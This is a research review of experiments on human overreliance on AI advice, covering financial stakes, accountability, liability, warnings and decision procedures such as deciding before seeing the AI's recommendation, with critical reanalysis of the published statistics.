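Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, put people under pressure in a task that normally has no consequences for them. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, they answered, saw an AI's prediction and could then change their answer. The AI was 86% accurate on the full test set, but the researchers chose reviews so that it would be wrong about half the time.

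One group expected a fixed payment, while the other could lose part of a bonus with each mistake. In a "high stakes" set of eight reviews, each mistake cost $0.80 of a possible $2 bonus, so three mistakes would eliminate it. In a "low stakes" set, each mistake cost $0.10 of a possible $1. The researchers eventually paid everyone the same.

The first experiment compared 85 people who saw no explanation of the AI's predictions. When people started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, those facing high stakes switched to its answer more often than those on fixed pay (p = 0.008). When people started with a right answer and the AI was wrong, high stakes made no difference (p = 0.995), but those facing low stakes gave up their right answers more often than those on fixed pay (p = 0.013).

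A second experiment, with 76 people, added explanations from LIME, a method that highlights the words that most influenced the AI's prediction. High stakes no longer made people significantly more likely to accept correct advice. People facing low stakes again gave up correct answers more often than people on fixed pay.

In Haduong and Smith's two experiments, high stakes reduced underreliance in one and did not reduce overreliance relative to fixed pay in either. These results are narrower than their conclusion, also stated in the paper's subtitle, that pressure improves the use of AI advice. In the discussion, they credit pressure with reducing overreliance, but the measure they cite is how often people accepted right advice. Accuracy was 48% or 49% in every group, about what people would get by tossing a coin. The published effect sizes are also only about 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1,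 far too small to be significant with so few people, so some of these figures may be misprints.

### More at stake, more overreliance

In a separate paper also called *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) found that higher stakes made overreliance worse. Participants learned to diagnose a made-up bone disease in virtual creatures built from blocks. They diagnosed 40 "X-rays" alone, then again with an AI that was right on 28 of them.

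For the low-stakes group, the disease was mild, and a £1.50 bonus would shrink if accuracy fell below 75%. For the raised-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, the screen displayed a warning, and a £4.50 bonus would shrink if accuracy fell below 90% and disappear at 75%. Anyone in this group who copied all of the AI's answers would have scored 70% and, under the announced rules, lost the whole bonus. (Everyone in fact received £4.50.)

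Among the 52 people in the analysis, the raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate, and accepted wrong advice significantly more often. When people had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, the median person kept the right answer 42% of the time with low stakes and 33% with raised stakes (p = 0.054).

In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong. Each extra standard deviation of time was associated with about three times the odds (an odds ratio of 3.09). In the raised-stakes group, the odds ratio was almost exactly 1 (3.09 × 0.32), so people who took longer were about as likely to resist wrong advice as those who answered faster. Johnson describes people with raised stakes as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they took, but these figures don't support that.

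Johnson suggests that people who were unsure of their own diagnosis may have deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps because this spread the responsibility, but the experiment did not test this. It is also unclear how different the stakes felt to the two groups, because the median participant in both rated the diagnosis's importance at the top of the scale. The raised-stakes group had both more money to lose and a harder target, so the target may have caused some of the effect.

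### Paying for right answers

Much larger experiments have found that pay can reduce overreliance, although a lot of it remains. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In three experiments, each with 812 to 853 people, some participants gained $0.10 for every right answer, lost $0.10 for every wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Others had no money at stake.

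| Share of questions answered correctly | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI available, no money at stake | 10% | 11% | 7% |
| AI available, money at stake | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 28% | 27% |
| No AI, money at stake | 33% | 27% | 27% |

In Studies 2 and 3, people could choose whether to see the AI's answer, and they asked for it less often when money was at stake. In Study 3, they asked an average of 4.53 times out of six with money at stake, compared with 5.27 without. In Study 4, the answer appeared automatically, and having money at stake still doubled the share of correct answers.

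Even so, people with the AI and money at stake did much worse than people without the AI. In Study 3 they answered 16% of the questions correctly and declined to answer 8%, so they got about 76% wrong. They lost an average of 6 cents per question, but would have lost nothing if they had always said "I don't know".

The AI was nearly always wrong, so anything that made people ignore it would have improved their scores. These experiments therefore can't show whether money helps people tell good advice from bad. Marcoccia and colleagues also did not record whether people looked up answers elsewhere, and the money may have led some of them to use a search engine.

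In Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), participants solved short reasoning problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. They could consult an AI chat on most problems, and hidden instructions made it answer some correctly and others incorrectly. In the third experiment, 238 people earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every problem whether they had been right. Another 212 people got neither the extra pay nor the feedback.

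Among people who opened the chat, those with pay and feedback rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so overreliance was lower and underreliance was no higher. Across all problems where AI was available, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 63.3%.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from the pay, because the same people also received feedback. Feedback may have mattered a lot, since someone who copies the AI's answer and immediately learns it was wrong has a good reason to check the next one. Few people who use AI at work find out that quickly. Pay and feedback also raised accuracy on problems without AI, from 42.4% to 64.2%, so people may have become better at the problems rather than at judging the advice. They still accepted more than half of the wrong advice.

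Pay doesn't always have even this effect. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy did not significantly improve human raters' accuracy, with or without AI assistance, and did not appear to reduce overreliance. Without assistance, for example, accuracy was 67.3% with no bonus and 68.9% with one. The paper contrasts this with earlier work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which higher pay reduced overreliance.

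Performance pay can also increase reliance. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) asked almost 1,500 people to estimate prices with an algorithm's help. People whose pay depended on their performance relied on the algorithm more than people on fixed pay. Greiner and colleagues cite experiments from 1986 and 1990 in which incentives seemed to reduce reliance by encouraging people to put in effort of their own that did not help. If an algorithm is better than its users, relying on it more will usually improve their estimates, but this does not mean they are recognizing its mistakes.

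### Paying people to think for themselves

A company could pay people for working out the answer without the AI instead of raising the reward for being right. Holstein and colleagues tested this on 180 people who had five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs. People saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves. One group received a flat reward for each right answer. Another received a smaller reward plus a bonus for each photograph they classified correctly themselves. For the third group, the bonus was larger but available only when the AI's confidence was low.

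| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus only when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra for solving it oneself | none | 3p | 6p |
| AI's answer accepted outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer outright, but accuracy hardly changed. Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus significantly improved accuracy, but the improvement was only 0.09 standard deviations. In groups of 60, that would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5, which is far from significant. The published value is 5.04, probably because the researchers weighted the data in a way that made the sample look much larger than it was. The fall in outright acceptance is large enough to remain significant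 despite this problem.

The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs completed gives roughly 15.4 right answers per person, compared with 16.3 for people with no bonus. A hospital might accept the slower pace if errors were dangerous, but a company with a long queue of routine cases might not.

Targeting the bonus did seem to direct effort to the right photographs. On photographs that people usually classify better than the AI, accuracy was 57.3% with the targeted bonus, 49.9% with no bonus and 48.2% with the bonus on every photograph.

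Some people collected the bonus by choosing to solve the photograph themselves and then entering the answer the AI had just shown them. In the group with a bonus on every photograph, people chose to solve it themselves and gave the AI's answer in 45.4% of decisions, compared with 17.3% in the group with no bonus. In some of these cases, the person must have solved the photograph and given the same answer as the AI because both were right. But participants also wrote that they had claimed the bonus when they already agreed with the AI. An employer who rewards staff for "independent review" could easily end up paying them to copy the AI's answer.

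### Having to justify a decision

When money is at stake, people lose it only if their answer is wrong, whereas having to justify a decision can also expose poor reasoning behind a right answer. The flight-simulator experiments suggested that accountability could reduce automation errors, and Lerner and Tetlock's review listed the conditions under which it improves judgment. However, few if any experiments completed since 2023 seem to have randomly required some users of AI advice to justify their decisions and then counted how much wrong advice they accepted. Few if any seem to have compared accountability for the process with accountability for the outcome. Kupfer and colleagues told job screeners to expect questions, but only as part of a longer message about responsibility.

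*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, an experiment at the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, is under way and due to run until December 2027. Participants forecast demand for a product with or without an AI tool. The researchers separately vary how much participants trust the tool and how accountable they are for its errors, so they should be able to tell the two effects apart.

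The evidence on responsibility is less direct. Haduong and Smith describe a 2023 study in which Gazit and colleagues surveyed business managers and found that the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and led to less appropriate reliance on AI. This could mean accepting more wrong advice or rejecting more right advice, and these problems need opposite remedies. The managers also reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work.

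### Following the AI as a defence against blame

Accountability could even increase overreliance. A doctor who wrongly overrules the AI has to explain why, but can point to the AI's recommendation after wrongly following it. If doctors therefore expect more blame for overruling the AI, they may follow it to protect themselves, even when overruling it would be better for the patient.

Suppose that when an AI and a doctor disagree about a diagnosis, the AI is right in 40% of cases, the doctor is right in 50%, and both are wrong in the other 10%. The doctor expects one unit of blame for a mistake made by following the AI and two units for a mistake made by overruling it:

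- Following the AI when they disagree: 60% × 1 = 0.6 units of expected blame
- Overruling it: 50% × 2 = 1.0 units

The doctor therefore avoids blame by following the less accurate source. Making the doctor more accountable doesn't help, because if all the blame doubles, following the AI remains just as attractive by comparison.

The opposite can happen too. If people think a professional should catch a machine's mistakes, following a wrong recommendation may bring more blame than making an honest error of judgment. Doctors would then reject some advice that is better than their own opinion.

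*Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments (Irlenbusch, 2026), describes an experiment by Feier and colleagues (2022) in which people who had delegated a task received milder punishment for a bad result if a machine had failed. Delegating to another person did not reduce punishment comparably. The survey also describes two experiments by Hüholt and Szech (2026) in which people facing moral choices with real consequences for donations delegated them to an AI more often than to another human. Irlenbusch interprets this as a way of offloading responsibility.

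These results show that people can deflect blame onto a machine and suggest that some take advantage of this. But in both cases people handed the whole decision to the machine. Someone who receives advice still makes the decision, and others may be less forgiving when that person could have rejected the advice.

By contrast, Irlenbusch cites a study by Allen and Choudhury (2022), in which experienced workers were more averse to an algorithm's advice because they felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting a mistake. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla similarly predict, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, that more accountable people will be less swayed by an algorithm's high but imperfect accuracy rate because they analyze information more critically.

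The money experiments do not settle whether people follow AI advice to protect themselves from blame, because a wrong decision loses the same bonus whether or not the person followed the AI. In a better test, researchers would tell all participants that a reviewer will question their decisions, but tell only half of them that the reviewer will see what the AI recommended. If people follow the AI to protect themselves, they should accept more wrong advice when the reviewer can see it, because advice the reviewer can't see is harder to use as an excuse. Researchers could then change what participants are told about the reviewer's opinion of people who overrule the AI, to see whether that removes the effect.

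### Liability for the damage

In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) use a mathematical model to work out whether the user or the manufacturer of an AI should be legally liable for compensating a person harmed by a decision. Their conclusions depend on the model's assumptions about how users and manufacturers behave, not on experimental data.

In the model, the manufacturer first decides how accurate to make the AI and what to charge. The user then decides whether to buy it and how much effort to put into judging each case. A bad decision may harm a third party, who has no influence on what happens.

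If users know how accurate the AI is, the best rule is to make them pay for all the damage. They then have good reason to make an effort, and they will pay less for an AI that is likely to lead to compensation claims against them. The manufacturer therefore loses money by selling an inaccurate AI and has a reason to improve it, even without being liable.

This no longer holds when users overestimate the AI's accuracy. Suppose an AI's mistakes cause €10,000 of damage in 10% of cases, but a user believes it is 2%. The user will pay €1,000 per case on average but expects to pay only €200. As a result, the user pays too much for the AI and puts too little effort into their own judgment. The manufacturer can exploit this mistake by choosing a level of accuracy that is worse for society. Making the manufacturer pay for part of the damage can correct this, and under some conditions it also leads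 users to make more effort.

In this model, "effort" means learning something the AI doesn't predict, not verifying the AI's prediction. For example, the AI might predict whether a patient has cancer, while the doctor works to find out whether a patient with cancer would benefit from an expensive treatment. The model therefore doesn't predict whether a liable doctor would recheck the scan.

Liability law is still changing. The European Union revised its Product Liability Directive in October 2024 to cover software, which makes it easier to hold manufacturers responsible. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive in February 2025. Reminding the user who expects to pay €200 that they are liable would do little good, because they already know this and are wrong only about how often the AI fails.

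## Why do reminders and warnings often fail to improve decisions?

A warning or reminder leads a user to correct an AI's error only if six steps succeed. The user has to notice the message, believe it, remember it when the wrong advice appears, check the advice, find the error, and come up with a better answer themselves. Even if each step succeeds 80% of the time once the previous ones have, the message leads users to correct only about a quarter of the errors (0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26).

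### Where messages fail

Experimenters usually make sure that participants read the reminder or warning, so there is little laboratory evidence of people failing to notice it. A few participants do miss it, like the students in Skitka's study who thought the aid was perfect. Many more people probably miss it outside the laboratory, because nobody makes them read the disclaimer under a chatbot's answer.

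Reminders and warnings seem to fail more often because they contain nothing new than because people disbelieve them. Vicente and Matute's students, for example, had a fair idea of the AI's error rate without being told. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, the job screeners who were warned still remembered the warning after both tasks, but the experiment was too short to show much about whether people would remember it over a month of daily use.

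There is better evidence that people can read a reminder or warning and still follow wrong advice. In *Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025), 810 volunteers sorted ten statements about nutrition into facts and myths. One of the myths was that pregnant women should eat for two. For each statement, people could answer straight away or click to see ChatGPT's verdict, and then click again to see its reasons. Everyone had read a general warning that the AI's suggestions might not be accurate and a mild reminder of responsibility, which said that whether to use the suggestions was entirely up to them.

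Four of the AI's ten verdicts were wrong. On those statements, people who looked at the verdict gave the right answer 23% of the time, compared with 57% for people who didn't look. Part of this gap probably arose because people looked when they didn't know the answer. But about half of the participants agreed with the AI every time they looked. The study had no group without the messages, so the messages may have helped, but a lot of overreliance clearly remained.

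People who reconsider their answer may still not recognise the AI's error. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets in which people received AI advice on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. When the AI disagreed with someone's answer, people kept their own answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they mostly kept their own answer in both cases.

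Finally, someone who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people. The questions ranged from advanced science to spotting deception. The AI got 31.1% of the questions wrong, but only 8.9% were questions that the AI got wrong and people got right. Even if someone had pointed out every AI error, replacing those answers with the human ones would have corrected fewer than three in ten.

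### Quick and careful thinking

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why people don't check AI advice, and these lead to different predictions about messages. Kupfer and colleagues relied on the Elaboration Likelihood Model, which holds that a message works by moving people from quick rules of thumb to careful thinking. This shift takes both motivation and ability, so a warning should do little for people who are rushed or don't know the subject.

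The evidence only partly fits this explanation. Warned job screeners opened more pages but did not spend more time on them, which doesn't look much like slow thinking. In Mei and colleagues' experiment, people who described themselves as more careful decision-makers spent longer on ChatGPT's reasons, by about half a second for each additional point on a 12-point scale, but they did not judge the statements significantly better.

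People can also use material intended for careful thinking as a quick cue. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, argue that some people study an AI's explanation critically, while others see the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. A disclaimer could work the same way, since some of Todkar's participants said the disclaimer made the AI seem honest.

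This makes the theory hard to refute. If a message works, researchers can say it prompted careful thinking, and if it fails, they can say people treated it as a cue. To test the theory properly, they would have to measure the thinking itself, for example by tracking where people look on the screen. Matschak and colleagues acknowledge they did not measure it directly.

### Passing responsibility to the machine

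Users who think of the AI as a colleague may leave some of the checking to it, as Skitka's crew members may have done with each other. This explanation is called diffusion of responsibility. It predicts that people who hold the AI more responsible will accept more of its errors, and that a reminder will help by making them feel responsible again.

Matschak and colleagues tested the first prediction on 200 people, who judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could change their answer after seeing the AI's. The researchers had tampered with the AI's data so that its answers were wrong half the time. About half the participants also saw an explanation of which features of the car had influenced the AI.

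Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent tended to hold it more responsible for the outcome. Those who held it more responsible more often changed a right answer to a wrong one, but were not significantly more likely to change a wrong answer to a right one. On average, participants made 1.0 harmful changes and 0.6 helpful ones over the twelve cars.

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can increase overreliance by shifting responsibility to the AI. The evidence for this is weak. They randomly assigned only the explanations, and seeing explanations correlated only weakly (about 0.10) with holding the AI responsible and with making harmful changes. With 200 people, neither correlation is statistically significant (p is roughly 0.15, calculated from the published figures).

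The other links depend on a questionnaire that people filled in after the task. By then, someone who had copied the AI's answers could reasonably say that the AI was responsible for the outcome. Following the advice may therefore have led people to feel that the AI was responsible, rather than the reverse. The paper still recommends messages such as "Final decision authority remains with you", which the experiment did not test.

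In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) instead varied how much choice people had. Their 274 participants supervised a delivery drone through ten simulated emergencies, with up to seven seconds to pick an action in each. A simulated AI left them six, four, two or one of six possible actions and greyed out the rest as unsafe. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so that everyone had experienced a failure before rating their own responsibility.

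People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from each other. Users of an ordinary AI adviser are free to reject its advice, so most of them may already feel responsible, as Kupfer and colleagues suspected of their control group. A reminder would then do little to increase that feeling.

Feeling responsible also wasn't associated with better decisions. The people left with only one action felt the least responsible but made the best decisions, because the AI had removed all the wrong actions. In the nine emergencies that counted towards their accuracy, the AI never removed the right action, so the experiment can't show whether people who feel more responsible are better at catching an AI's mistakes.

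Some people are also more inclined to let someone else decide. Mei and colleagues measured this tendency, known as buck-passing, with questionnaire items such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me". People with high scores looked at ChatGPT's verdict on 33% of the statements they had to judge, compared with 25% for people with low scores, and said they relied on it more. But they spent less time on its reasons when they opened them.

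These differences were small. People spent an average of 14 seconds on the reasons, and each extra point on the 12-point buck-passing scale went with 0.4 seconds less. High scorers judged 68% of the statements correctly, compared with 71% for low scorers. After the researchers adjusted for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI, the link between buck-passing and looking at the verdict was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Still, telling people that the decision was up to them did not remove the tendency.

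If people want to shift responsibility for their decisions, an AI adviser may be no better for this than a human one. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants rated how much responsibility lay with an adviser rather than with the person who followed the advice. For selfish advice, the average rating was 35.7 for AI advisers and 37.8 for human advisers, a statistically significant but very small difference.

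### When checking isn't worth the effort

People may understand a warning and accept that they are responsible, but still not check the AI's advice because checking would take too much effort, as in Holstein and colleagues' model. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies a related problem, in which people receive AI advice and then decide how much more information to gather.

In Chen and colleagues' model, a person starts with a belief about how likely each possible situation is and updates it after seeing the advice. They can then gather more information, which takes more effort the more it reduces their uncertainty. They choose the information that gives them the best result after subtracting this effort. Chen and colleagues assess the quality of the final decision without subtracting the effort, because other people often see only the decision.

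One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. Not treating always has a value of zero.

| Patient's condition | Share of patients | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, treatment helps a little | 30% | +1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe, treatment helps a lot | 10% | +3 |

Without an AI, the doctor benefits from doing some tests. Her decisions then have an average value of 0.364 per patient and the tests cost 0.244, which leaves a net value of 0.120.

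Now suppose an AI identifies every severe case without error but can't tell the other two groups apart. The doctor treats the severe cases immediately, which is worth 0.300 per patient on average (10% × 3). Of the remaining patients, one third would benefit slightly from treatment and two thirds would be harmed. Testing them perfectly would add an average of 0.33 per patient, but the testing itself would subtract 0.64. Less thorough tests would also subtract more than they add, so she stops testing and leaves all of these patients untreated.

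The value of the doctor's decisions falls by 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300, because the low-risk patients now go without a treatment that would have helped them. But her net result rises from 0.120 to 0.300 because she no longer pays for tests.

The doctor in this example isn't overrelying on the AI, because its advice is always right and she knows exactly what it can and can't detect. A warning would give her no new information, and a reminder that the decision is hers would not make the tests cheaper. If people behave like this doctor, a message will lead to more checking only if it changes what they believe about the AI or about the consequences of a mistake. This fits the experiments in which paying people for right answers reduced overreliance, since they lost money when they made mistakes. A reminder usually doesn't make the consequences of a mistake any worse.

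However, saving effort can't fully explain overreliance. Chen and colleagues prove that, in their model, advice never makes decisions worse on average when there are only two possible situations, such as disease or no disease. The tissue samples in Vicente and Matute's third experiment were either positive or negative and easy to check, yet people with the AI made about twice as many mistakes as people without it. The model assumes that people know how reliable the advice is, so these participants may have misjudged when they could trust the AI, or stopped looking at the samples.

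### Why general distrust isn't enough

Suppose that a message does make people doubt the AI, so that they sometimes set its advice aside and decide as they would have done alone. Whether this improves their decisions depends on four numbers:

- **a** is the probability that the AI is right.
- **h** is the probability that the person is right when deciding alone.
- **w** is the share of wrong advice that the person sets aside in order to decide again.
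- **r** is the share of right advice that the person sets aside in order to decide again.

Someone who follows all the advice has an accuracy of a. By deciding again, they correct some of the AI's errors, which adds (1 − a) × w × h. But they also replace some right answers with wrong ones, which subtracts a × r × (1 − h). Their accuracy becomes:

a + (1 − a)wh − ar(1 − h)

This is higher than a only if:

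w ÷ r > a(1 − h) ÷ ((1 − a)h)

The right-hand side is the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 70%, this is 1.71. To benefit from deciding again, the person must be at least 1.71 times as likely to set aside wrong advice as right advice. The table compares someone who distrusts all advice equally with someone who is better at spotting errors.

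| Out of 100 cases | Sets aside 20% of all advice | Sets aside 60% of wrong and 10% of right advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| New errors added | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 86 |

The more accurate the AI, the more selective people have to be. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the person is still right 70% of the time, the threshold rises to 8.1. General distrust helps only when the threshold is below 1, which happens when the AI is less accurate than the person, as the worst lie detector in Bhattacharya and colleagues' experiment was.

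*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well people tell the AI's errors from its correct answers, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they act. A message could change either. A general warning may change only the criterion, so that people reject advice on weaker evidence but are no better at recognising errors. For example, someone who rejects 20% of the AI's correct advice and 20% of its incorrect advice has a sensitivity of zero.

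How suspicious people should be also depends on how bad it is to miss an error compared with changing a true statement. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for how strong the evidence should be before someone corrects a statement in AI-assisted work. If 80% of the statements are true and both mistakes are equally bad, the evidence should be at least four times as likely to appear with a false statement as with a true one. If 95% are true, it should be at least 19 times as likely. Weaker evidence is enough if missing an error is worse. A hospital might therefore reasonably accept more false alarms, and even lower overall accuracy, to miss fewer tumours.

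The 1.71 threshold assumes that the person is equally likely to be right whether the AI is right or wrong. But people and AI systems often get the same questions wrong. When Mei and colleagues' participants did not look at the AI's verdict, they were right on 84% of the statements that the AI judged correctly but only 57% of those it got wrong.

When the AI is more accurate than the person, this overlap raises the threshold. Suppose the person is still right 70% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time when the AI is wrong. They would have to set aside wrong advice at least twice as often as right advice. In Xu and colleagues' study, the majority of the people who answered a question were right 49.9% of the time, and the AI was right 68.9% of the time. With these figures, the threshold would be about 2.2 if the people's errors and the AI's were independent. It is about 3.1 after accounting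 for how rarely people were right when the AI was wrong.

In Berger and colleagues' results, when the AI disagreed with people, they kept their own answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right, a ratio of 1.2. The ratio would have had to be above 1.6 for them to do better than by always accepting the AI's answer, because the AI disagreed and was right in about 21 of every 100 cases, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13 (21 ÷ 13 ≈ 1.6). On these averages, they would have got about 3.5 more of every 100 cases right by always accepting the AI's answer, although in some of the datasets people with advice did better than the AI alone. A general warning could easily make people like these do worse, because they already reject most of the good advice that contradicts them.

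## Do changes to the decision procedure work better than messages?

Some changes to the decision procedure probably reduce overreliance more than messages do. A changed procedure makes people do something different each time, such as answering before they see the advice, so it doesn't depend on them remembering a message. But it can also make people reject good advice, and it improves decisions only if they reject wrong advice selectively enough to pass the threshold in the formula above. Researchers have rarely tested a message and a procedure in the same experiment.

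### Deciding before seeing the advice

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested how the order of judgment and advice affected the answers of 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The trainees read 12 classroom scenarios, including one about a student who rarely spoke in front of the class but took notes, finished tasks and took part in other ways. For each, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched those of an expert panel.

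Yan randomly assigned 80 trainees to each of three procedures. The first group made a decision, read the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. The second group read the recommendation together with the scenario, made a decision, and could revise it after a prompt to reread the scenario. The third group worked without AI. Six of the 12 recommendations were good, and six were misleading but professionally worded. In the example scenario, the misleading recommendation treated a student's silence as a lack of engagement and suggested calling on students at random.

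| | Decided first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading advice: right answer | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Misleading advice: copied in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Misleading advice: other mistake | 20.7% | 16.0% |
| Good advice: right answer | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Trainees who decided before seeing the AI's advice copied misleading advice much less often than those who saw it first. Most of this difference came from more right answers (p < 0.001), though some trainees made a different mistake instead. When the advice was misleading, trainees who saw it first did significantly worse than trainees without AI, while those who decided first did about as well.

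These trainees still changed some of their answers after committing to them, so they weren't simply sticking to their first answers regardless of the advice. When the advice was good, they changed a wrong answer to a right one in 19.5% of all cases. When it was misleading, they changed a right answer to a wrong one in 10.3%.

The procedure's effect on underreliance is less certain. With good advice, the two AI groups differed by only one point, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 12 points worse for deciding first to 3 points better. A loss on good advice matters more with an AI that is usually right. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and people respond to good and bad advice as these trainees did. Deciding first would then add about 2.4 right answers per 100:

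20% × 16.2 − 80% × 1.0 ≈ 2.4

If the true loss on good advice were 12 points, the same procedure would cost more than six right answers per 100.

Only the group that saw the advice first received the prompt to reread, so the procedures also differed in more than their order. Yan did not preregister the analysis, but found a similar result after adding back the participants excluded for rushing or failing an attention check.

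Deciding before seeing the advice didn't slow these trainees down. The group that saw the advice first took somewhat longer, but it also had to answer twice. A teacher who normally accepts the AI's plan at once would lose time by working out their own plan first.

People often overrely on AI advice even when they decide before seeing it. Bo and colleagues' control group answered first and still accepted more than half of the wrong advice that contradicted their answers.

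### Making people wait or ask

Yan's experiment builds on *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which compared having people decide before seeing the AI's advice with two other ways of interrupting quick acceptance. These are called cognitive forcing functions. In medicine, they include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", when doctors pause before settling on a diagnosis.

The 199 participants were shown photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the forcing designs, people either answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately.

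| Picking the ingredient to remove | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people were still far less accurate than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy with forcing was only one point higher than with the ordinary designs. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the 19-point improvement on those meals should have added nearly five points overall. This implies that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to 67% because people rejected more good suggestions.

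Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that people least liked the designs that most reduced overreliance. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they were not significantly less willing to use them or less trusting of the AI. They also preferred the forcing designs to having no AI. The conclusion rests mainly on a correlation in which people who liked or trusted a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. Trusting people may overrely under any design, so the correlation doesn't show that a design has to annoy people to work.

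The forcing designs may help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort got the complete choice right significantly more often with forcing (11% of the time, compared with 2% without it), while the improvement for other people was not significant (6%, compared with 3%). But both groups improved by a similar amount at picking the ingredient alone. *AI Watchdog* describes a later experiment with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was most marked among participants who don't enjoy mental effort.

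Deciding first can also encourage people to use good help. *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) gave 130 people two brain teasers whose obvious answer is usually wrong. People who could ask ChatGPT immediately got 48.8% right. People who first had a chance to answer alone got 38.5% right before they had help and 66.7% after, and they used about twice as many prompts as the first group. Perhaps trying the puzzle showed them how hard it was. ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so the experiment could not measure overreliance, and two puzzles are a narrow test.

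### Explanations that expose the error

Explanations often fail to help people catch an AI's mistakes because checking the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem. Someone who finds a logic question too much effort to work through, for example, will probably also skip a long argument about it and accept the AI's answer.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023). Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some saw only the exit the AI chose, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

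The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in a large maze of 50 by 50 squares. People could solve a small maze themselves, so the route saved them little work. Solving a large maze alone took much longer than following the route to check whether it hit a wall.

The same route written out in words ("left, up, right..."), which people had to trace step by step, did not reduce overreliance. In the version that was easiest to check, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version followed a wrong answer, but the test was exploratory and had only 15 people.

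These results fit the view that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. That view also explains why higher pay reduced overreliance in the same task. A good explanation makes checking easier, which a reminder to check doesn't do.

Mazes are an unusually favourable case because a wrong route always breaks a visible rule. A chatbot's explanation of a wrong medical answer may contain only a false statement that the reader doesn't recognise as false. The software also had to detect the error before it could colour the route blue. If a real system could do that reliably, it could correct its answer instead of leaving the user to catch the mistake.

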